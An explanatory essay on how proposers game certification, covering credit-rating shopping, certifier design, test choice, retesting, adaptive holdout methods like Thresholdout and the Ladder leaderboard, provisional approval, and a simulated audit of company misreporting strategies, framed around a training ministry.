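- Almost a third of the projects with one published rating have a hidden low one. Each of these costs £1 million and is worth £800,000 on average.
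- An issuer that bought only one rating gets £1.43 million for a project that would have sold for £1.71 million if investors had known.
- Issuers spend money on second ratings that cost more to produce than they are worth.

Shopping therefore does harm even when investors aren't naive, as long as they don't know how many ratings the issuer bought. The ministry has the same difficulty in setting a threshold without knowing K.

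The agencies have little reason to supply this information. Sangiorgi and Spatt prove that if agencies can choose whether to announce each purchase, the efficient, transparent outcome may not last, because an agency can gain by keeping its sales secret and charging more. They compare this to an exam where candidates can choose to have only their highest score reported. Candidates then take the exam too often, and the testing body collects the extra fees.

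Their favourable result for transparency holds only if investors draw the right conclusion from a missing rating. The students in Farina and colleagues' experiment did not discount selected evidence enough, even when they knew how many draws the proposer had seen. A policymaker would therefore be safer obtaining the hidden ratings as well as their number.

### Disclosing every rating that an issuer requested

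The SEC (2009), the US securities regulator, proposed requiring issuers to disclose some preliminary ratings. SEC staff explained that issuers would have to do this when the final rating came from a different agency, and would also have to disclose final ratings they had obtained but not used. Investors would then know when an issuer might have shopped around for a rating.

Skreta and Veldkamp had objected that an issuer could evade such a rule by changing the security slightly after a poor rating, so that the rating no longer applied to it. The proposal, published in the Federal Register next to the *Concept Release on Possible Rescission of Rule 436(g)* (2009), required disclosure even if the issuer had changed the security since the preliminary rating.

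The SEC did not adopt the proposal. Sangiorgi and Spatt explain that Congress left it out of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, and that the SEC then gave it lower priority. The disclosure rules that took effect in June 2015 cover preliminary ratings that the rating agency expects to publish. They don't cover the ones investors need to know about, which are provisional ratings that led the issuer to go to another agency.

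The European Union went further. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises rating agencies there, explains in *Disclosure requirements for initial reviews and preliminary ratings* that disclosure should warn investors about possible shopping and discourage issuers from it. The concern was first about complex securities like CDOs, but later revisions covered other issuers and kinds of debt. Preliminary ratings are hard to define, however. ESMA's *Guidelines on disclosure requirements for initial reviews and preliminary ratings* (2022) record complaints that the phrase "hypothetical financial instrument" might cover conversations unrelated to shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp had predicted this problem, since informal advice about how an agency would rate a bond can be very close to a rating.

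The EU's credit rating regulation (2009) also has an article on double ratings for securitisations, which are securities built from pools of loans. Requiring two published ratings reduces the bias but doesn't remove it if the issuer can choose among more than two agencies. The average of the best two of three independent ratings is still 0.42 standard deviations too high, compared with 0.85 for the best rating alone.

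Sangiorgi and Spatt review the evidence on whether issuers shop for ratings. Kronlund found that corporate bonds had relatively higher ratings where shopping was more likely, and that investors seemed to allow for this in the prices they paid. Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose and became less closely related to bond yields as competition increased from Fitch, the third large agency. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities with only one rating were the most likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if their issuers had hidden other ratings.

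Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found the opposite among CDOs, where those with more ratings defaulted more often even though investors had accepted lower yields on them. Neither shopping by issuers nor correct pricing by investors explains this. All four studies are about whether shopping happens or how investors respond to it, so they provide little evidence on whether a disclosure rule would stop it.

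A job-training ministry could enforce such a rule more easily by putting the duty on the evaluators. It could accept reports only from accredited evaluators and require them to register each commission before starting work. The ministry would then know how many reports to expect.

### What a monopoly certifier reveals

Even a certifier that makes no errors may prefer to reveal very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that learns a seller's quality and decides how much to tell buyers about it. The seller, who is in the proposer's position, decides only whether to apply and does not choose which test or result to present.

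Suppose courses are worth £10,000, £20,000 or £30,000 to buyers, in equal numbers, and each provider knows the value of its own. If buyers assume the worst about an uncertified course, it sells for £10,000. A monopoly certifier can then charge just under £10,000 to give every course the same certificate. Certified courses sell for their average value of £20,000, so every provider applies because it keeps slightly more than the £10,000 it would get without a certificate. The certifier collects nearly all the value above the minimum without helping buyers tell which courses are worth more.

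Lizzeri proves that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) adds that this result holds even when bribes are possible, because nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. But such a certificate gives providers no reason to invest in quality.

Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. In the example, a rival could offer the best providers a certificate of their true value for £5,000, leaving them with £25,000 each. This result is compatible with Skreta and Veldkamp's, which depends on noisy measurement. Lizzeri's certifiers measure quality exactly, so a second certifier doesn't give the provider another chance to be lucky.

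How certifiers charge can also affect how much they reveal. Under a 2008 settlement between the New York attorney general and the three largest rating agencies, issuers had to pay for a preliminary review whether or not they later used the rating, and the fee could not depend on the result. Sangiorgi and Spatt expect such fees to reduce shopping but not end it.

Pollrich and Strausz (2023) prove in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* that flat fees leave the certifier's maximum profit and the efficiency of trade unchanged, but make the most profitable certificates less informative. If the certifier in the example could charge according to the result, it could reveal every course's value and charge £0, £10,000 or £20,000, depending on the kind of course. Its average fee would still be £10,000. If the law requires a flat fee, it can earn the same amount from the uninformative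 certificate.

The model's certifiers are honest, so it leaves out the main purpose of the reform, which was to remove the agencies' reason to inflate ratings. It also assumes that every sale is worthwhile, so buyers' ignorance causes no bad purchases. A ministry that has to stop funding worthless courses can't assume this.

### Choosing a lenient certifier

A proposer can also choose who does the testing. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies the owner of an idea or product who chooses among certifiers, some more sympathetic to owners than others. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users.

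In a simplified version, suppose a course's net benefit (its benefit minus its cost) is equally likely to be anywhere from −£60,000 to £40,000. Buyers would refuse it without an endorsement, because the average is −£10,000. A strict certifier that endorses only courses with a positive net benefit would pass it 40% of the time. A lenient one that endorses everything above −£40,000 would pass it 80% of the time. Buyers would just be willing to accept the lenient certifier's endorsement, because the courses it endorses would have an average net benefit of zero, even though half of them cost more than they are worth. Buyers would not trust the endorsement of a certifier more lenient than this.

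If the range were −£80,000 to £20,000 instead, the most lenient certifier that could still persuade buyers would have to refuse everything below −£20,000. So the owner of a more attractive product can use a friendlier certifier, as Lerner and Tirole find in their fuller model. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested this in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* on the bodies that endorse technical standards, and found that higher-quality standards tended to go to bodies friendlier to the companies sponsoring them. Using a lenient certifier is therefore not, by itself, a sign of a weak proposal.

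In this model, users know how lenient each certifier is. If the ministry instead accepted every accredited evaluator's certificate on equal terms, a provider would gain nothing by choosing a strict one. An evaluator's leniency also works like a lasting gap, because the same evaluator would be just as generous with a new group of trainees. Registering every commission would not reveal that leniency if the provider hired only the most lenient evaluator. The ministry would have to compare evaluators on the same courses or assign them itself.

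### Choosing an easy test

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study a proposer that chooses the test and can hide a failure. The proposer initially knows no more about its quality than buyers do. Any test may produce no usable result, so a proposer that fails can claim that its test produced none. Buyers see which test it took only if it presents the result.

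Suppose course quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay the average quality they expect, and a test produces no result 10% of the time. In equilibrium, the provider sets the pass mark at 24, which is also the average quality of the courses that present nothing. Courses that pass have an average quality of 62.

The mark is this low because providers could otherwise gain by secretly taking a test with a lower one. Suppose buyers expected a pass mark of 54 and so valued a course without a certificate at about 31. A provider could secretly take a test with a pass mark of 31 instead, present the result if it passed, and collect 31 without a certificate if it didn't. Its average payment would be 52.4, compared with 50 from the expected test. Providers would keep lowering the mark until it equalled the price of a course with no certificate. DeMarzo and colleagues call the general result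 the minimum principle: the proposer's choice of which test to take and which results to hide makes the value of an uncertified proposal as low as possible.

A pass mark of 24 is too low to be very informative. With that mark, whether a course has a certificate accounts for 37% of the variation in quality. A mark of 54 would raise this to 62%, the most any single pass mark can achieve here, and providers would choose exactly 54 if a regulator banned easier tests. When tests are costly, a somewhat higher minimum standard can also save money, because fewer providers find them worth taking. A ministry that can only renew or refuse a course would need a different mark from buyers who can adjust the price, but it too could set a minimum standard instead of letting providers choose the test.

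A monopoly certifier would set a higher pass mark than the proposers would, though its aim is to earn more from fees. In one of DeMarzo and colleagues' examples, 47% of proposers take the test if they design it themselves, but only 30% do if a monopolist designs it and charges for it. More proposals therefore reach buyers without a test result.

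## Testing again after a pass

Some worthless courses will pass whatever the first test looks like. The ministry can catch some of them by testing again. A new sample will usually expose a course that passed by luck. But if a course passed because of a lasting gap, such as employers who always rate generously, repeating the same test will seem to confirm that the course works.

### What a new sample removes

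Suppose first that there are no lasting gaps and the provider's ten measures have independent errors. A worthless course passes on its best measure 40% of the time. The ministry then tests the same measure on a new intake at the 5% level. The provider can't choose again, so only 5% of the worthless courses that passed the first test pass the second, and the overall false pass rate is 40% × 5% = 2%.

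A course that improves every outcome by two standard errors almost always passes the first test, and passes the second 64% of the time. Requiring both tests therefore lets through as many of these good courses as a single fixed measure would, and fewer worthless ones. If the ministry will tolerate a 5% false pass rate overall, it can run the second test at the 12.5% level, and 80% of the good courses then pass. Testing again requires a second study and delays the decision until its results are in.

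Now suppose the measures also have lasting gaps, which vary around zero with the same variance as the sampling errors. The provider picks the measure with the highest total of gap and sampling error, so each accounts for half of the excess on average. With a standard error of £20 a month, the highest of ten measures overstates merit by about £44 on average. On a fresh sample, the same measure would still overstate it by about £22.

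More generally, the share of the excess from selection that survives a fresh sample is

Var(b) / (Var(b) + (1 − ρ) · Var(ε))

The factor 1 − ρ leaves out the luck common to all the measures. With equal variances, the share is one half if the errors are independent and two thirds if ρ = 0.5.

With equal variances and independent errors, 73% of worthless courses pass the first test, because some measures now make them look better than they are. Of those, 38% pass again on the same measure, so 28% of all worthless courses pass both tests, compared with 2% when there are no gaps. If the second study has four times as many trainees, the 38% rises to 68%, because chance is less likely to hide the gap.

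The fall between the two results shows the ministry roughly how much of the first was luck. What remains is merit plus the lasting gap, and the ministry can't separate them with the same measure, however many times it repeats the test. It needs a different measure, or has to wait until it can observe merit more directly.

### Choosing the second test

In a second test, the ministry can use new trainees, a new measure or both. The new measure would be an eleventh outcome that the provider has never seen, for example from the ministry's own survey. The table shows how often a worthless course passes a second 5% test after passing the first on the best of ten outcomes, with ρ = 0.5.

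| Second test | No lasting gaps | Gaps as variable as sampling errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure, new trainees | 5% | 44% |
| New measure, same trainees | 15% | 17% |
| New measure, new trainees | 5% | 12% |

Testing the same trainees again preserves the luck that all their outcomes share, and using the same measure again preserves its gap. Changing both is safest, but the rate is still 12% when there are gaps, because the new measure may also make the course look better than it is.

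If the ministry can afford only one change, the choice depends on what it suspects. Testing new trainees is better for a measure such as monthly earnings from payroll records, where a large gap is unlikely. For employers' ratings, a new measure is better, and also much cheaper if the ministry can still contact the original trainees.

A good course can fail on a new measure, for example if it helps people gain certificates but not earn more. The ministry can learn more by collecting both measures from the new intake. If the gain in certificates repeats but earnings don't rise, the first result was probably not luck, and the ministry has to decide whether certificates are a benefit it wants to pay for or a poor indicator of the benefit it wants.

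The ministry should also choose the second measure itself. A provider that knows which measures flatter its course could otherwise pick two of them.

### When the proposer can keep asking

So far the provider has had one attempt at the second test. Suppose instead that the ministry holds back half the trainees' records and lets the provider try different outcome definitions against them, reporting the exact result each time. The provider can use each result to design its next attempt. It gradually learns the peculiarities of those records, so they are no longer a fresh sample.

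*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how quickly this can happen in machine-learning competitions. The organiser publishes a set of cases but withholds the correct labels, and participants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A participant who knows nothing can submit random yes-or-no guesses, keep those that score at least 50%, and then submit the majority vote of the guesses they kept. Each of these matches slightly more of the hidden labels than chance would predict, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, this method scores about 61% on the leaderboard, but it would score 50% on new cases.

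A simple defence is for the ministry to tell the provider less. Suppose it reports only whether each attempt passed, and stops at the first pass. Until then the provider hears "fail" every time, so it could have written down its whole sequence of attempts at the start. The chance of a false pass across ten attempts at the 0.5% level is therefore at most 5%, even though the provider chose them one at a time. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use a more general version of this counting argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* for SparseValidate, an algorithm that answers only yes or no and limits the number of yeses.

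### Answering with added noise

Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, gives numerical answers. An analyst has full access to one dataset, the training set, while the tester keeps a second one, the holdout. The analyst may ask about any quantity that is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the share of cases a model predicts correctly. The tester sets a threshold, for example four percentage points, and a budget B, then proceeds as follows:

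1. Add random noise to the threshold.
2. For each question, calculate the average in the training set and in the holdout, and compare the difference with the noisy threshold plus a fresh piece of noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, report the training-set average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
4. If the difference is larger, report the holdout average with noise added, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.
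5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The noise keeps each answer from depending much on any single record, a property called differential privacy. An analyst who can't detect the influence of individual records can't tailor a result to them. The idea comes from the same team's earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the true value for the whole population until the budget runs out. The holdout has to grow with the budget, but only with the logarithm of the number of questions. The tester therefore needs extra holdout data mainly for questions where the training set was misleading.

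They tested Thresholdout on two datasets, each with 10,000 records and 10,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. An analyst picked variables whose correlation with the outcome had the same sign in both datasets, then used 500 of them to predict the outcome. On an ordinary holdout, the predictions appeared over 63% accurate, when their true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout's estimates stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. When the team made 20 of the variables slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good model using Thresholdout.

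The experiment used much less noise than the proof requires. With a budget of ten, the proof's formula requires about 70 million held-back records to keep 1,000 answers within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings aren't meant for direct use, and 10,000 records were enough in their experiment. A ministry with a few hundred trainees would still do better to limit the number of attempts and answer only "pass" or "fail".

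### The Ladder leaderboard

Blum and Hardt's Ladder uses a fixed step, say one percentage point, and adds no noise. The organiser calculates each new submission's error rate on the hidden labels. If it is lower than the participant's lowest published error rate by more than the step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it. Otherwise the participant sees the old figure again.

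If the published error is 30%, a submission with an error of 29.6% gets the answer 30%, and one with 28.7% gets 29%. Participants never see tiny differences between random guesses, so they can't use them. The published figure can also improve only about a hundred times, however many submissions a participant makes, which limits how much the participant can learn.

The guarantee covers the best submission so far, not every submission. For k submissions and n hidden labels, and leaving out constants, the published figure is within

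(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the true error of the best submission, with high probability. Under an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack produces an error that grows like √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √k by ten, but only doubles log k.

No leaderboard can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n), even if participants fix all their submissions in advance. The Ladder can therefore prevent most of the extra gain from learning from earlier scores, but not the gain from making many submissions.

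A fixed step is hard to choose in practice, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version in which a new submission has to beat the previous best by about one standard error of the difference between them. They applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, and the top of the ranking hardly changed. Participants had done little overfitting in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from the proof and simulated attacks.

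*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable, but also finds that if a participant holds several accounts, the number of hidden labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The ministry would face the same problem if a provider applied through ten subsidiaries. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the algorithm for each place in the ranking instead of one for each participant, which doesn't require knowing who owns which account.

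Both algorithms protect against luck in a particular sample. They compare the sample with the population on the same measure, so they don't help with a lasting gap.

### Approving now and withdrawing later

The ministry can instead renew the course provisionally and close it if it turns out badly. This gives the ministry a chance to observe the course's merit directly. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a regulator that learns an activity's true value only after the activity begins, when stopping it costs money.

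Suppose a five-year course has a 40% chance of a net benefit of £100,000 a year and a 60% chance of a net loss of the same size, and the first year reveals which. On average the course loses £20,000 a year, so a ministry that had to commit to all five years at the start would refuse it. If the ministry can close a bad course after the first year, that year still loses £20,000 on average, but the 40% chance of four more good years is worth £160,000. Approval is therefore worthwhile as long as closing a bad course costs less than about £233,000.

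The threat of closure can also keep good proposals away. Suppose a course has a 60% chance of being good, its provider earns £20,000 a year while it runs, and closure would cost the provider £200,000. The provider expects £68,000 in earnings and £80,000 in closure costs, so it doesn't apply. If the ministry promised never to close the course, the provider would apply, and the expected net benefit over five years would be £100,000. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that such a promise is sometimes best, and that a regulator can sometimes compromise by promising to reverse only the worst outcomes.

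A proposer can protect itself by making closure more expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which bought WhatsApp in 2014 with regulators' approval and later began to integrate the two platforms, making a break-up more expensive. A training provider could sign a long lease or enrol people on two-year courses. The ministry can limit this by setting conditions when it approves the course.

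In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) model a regulator who receives evidence gradually, both before and after approval. Under the best policy, the regulator abandons testing if its belief that the product is good falls low enough, approves the product if that belief rises high enough, and withdraws approval if the belief later falls below a level between the two. A ministry following this policy would sometimes leave a course running on evidence too weak to get a new one approved, because starting a course exposes people to possible harm, while more testing takes only money and time.

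Henry and colleagues also compare withdrawal with liability, under which a company pays for harm while a bad product stays on the market. Even if both lead to withdrawal at the same point, the company tests more beforehand under the threat of withdrawal, because liability reduces its expected profit more. When a good product would greatly benefit people other than the company, they recommend dropping liability and making both approval and withdrawal more lenient, so that companies keep testing. When those benefits are small, liability helps discourage excessive testing.

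*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for AI systems whose risks are uncertain. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

A ministry that plans a second test should announce it before the first. In *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019), approval is final, but the proposer keeps paying for research until the evaluator is satisfied or the proposer gives up. An evaluator that hasn't committed to a standard keeps asking for more evidence, since it doesn't bear the cost. The proposer expects this and gives up sooner after bad news. Both sides do better if the evaluator commits to a somewhat lower standard at the start.

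These models mostly assume that everyone sees the evidence. If the provider can choose what the ministry sees during the provisional year, it can present the same flattering measure again, and the ministry may never learn that it should close the course.

### Checking reports year after year

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports one figure in each of 12 rounds. The setting loosely follows European rules for large online platforms, with a report every six months for six years. The true figure is a share that usually starts at 50% and drifts slowly. When the auditor checks a round, it learns the true figure and flags the report if the two figures differ by more than sampling error would normally explain. For a report based on 1,000 people, that margin is about three percentage points.

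The company follows one of five strategies:

- **Cherry-picking:** in each round it draws five estimates with a standard deviation of four points and reports the highest.
- **Favourable definition:** it always reports five points above the truth, as if it had settled on one flattering way to calculate the figure.
- **Old figures:** it reports the value from two rounds earlier.
- **Smaller sample:** when the true figure is below 40%, it covers only 100 people and adds five points. The auditor's margin widens to nearly ten points.
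- **Honest when watched:** it reports truthfully in rounds it knows the auditor will check, and adds five points in the others.

The table gives the average round in which the auditor first flagged a report, over 30 runs, counting from round 0. Runs without a flag count as 12, and "never" means no run had a flag. For the smaller-sample strategy, the true figure starts at 30%.

| Strategy | One audit | Every third round | Four random rounds | Every third round, at least 500 people | More audits after a suspicious gap |
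|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picking | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Favourable definition | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Old figures | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Smaller sample | never | never | never | 2.0 | never |
| Honest when watched | never | never | never | never | never |

Regular audits catch cherry-picking fairly quickly because a lucky result in one round doesn't carry over to the next, so the company has to search again each time. Cherry-picking adds about 4.5 points on average, but in some rounds the excess is small enough to go undetected. The auditor catches the favourable definition even sooner because its five-point gap exceeds the margin every time.

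That second result depends on the auditor knowing the truth. An auditor who only recalculated the figure from new data using the company's definition would find no difference in any round. The simulation is therefore good evidence for giving auditors an independent way to observe merit, but not for repeating the company's own measurement.

A minimum sample size stops the company from using a small sample to avoid detection, but it also flags honest companies that serve few people. Escalation starts with fewer audits, so it catches most strategies later, but it audits every remaining round once it finds a suspicious gap. Against the favourable definition, it leaves half as much misreporting in unaudited rounds as auditing every third round does.

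The random audits in the table have a published schedule, so a company that is honest only when watched can avoid being caught. When Burnat and Davidson kept the schedule secret, the auditor always caught a company that added five points every round, on average in round 1.3. A company that guessed the schedule and reported honestly in the rounds it guessed lasted until round 2.1 on average. A ministry could announce that it will recheck some courses without saying which ones or when.

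Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. With four audits at the 5% level, between 16% and 20% of honest companies get at least one flag because of sampling error. A Bonferroni correction lowers this to between 4% and 7%, but the correction also delays the average detection of cherry-picking from round 2.7 to round 4.2 when audits occur every third round. The simulation includes no profits or penalties, so it can't show which strategy a real company would choose, or whether a flag would make it stop cherry-picking.
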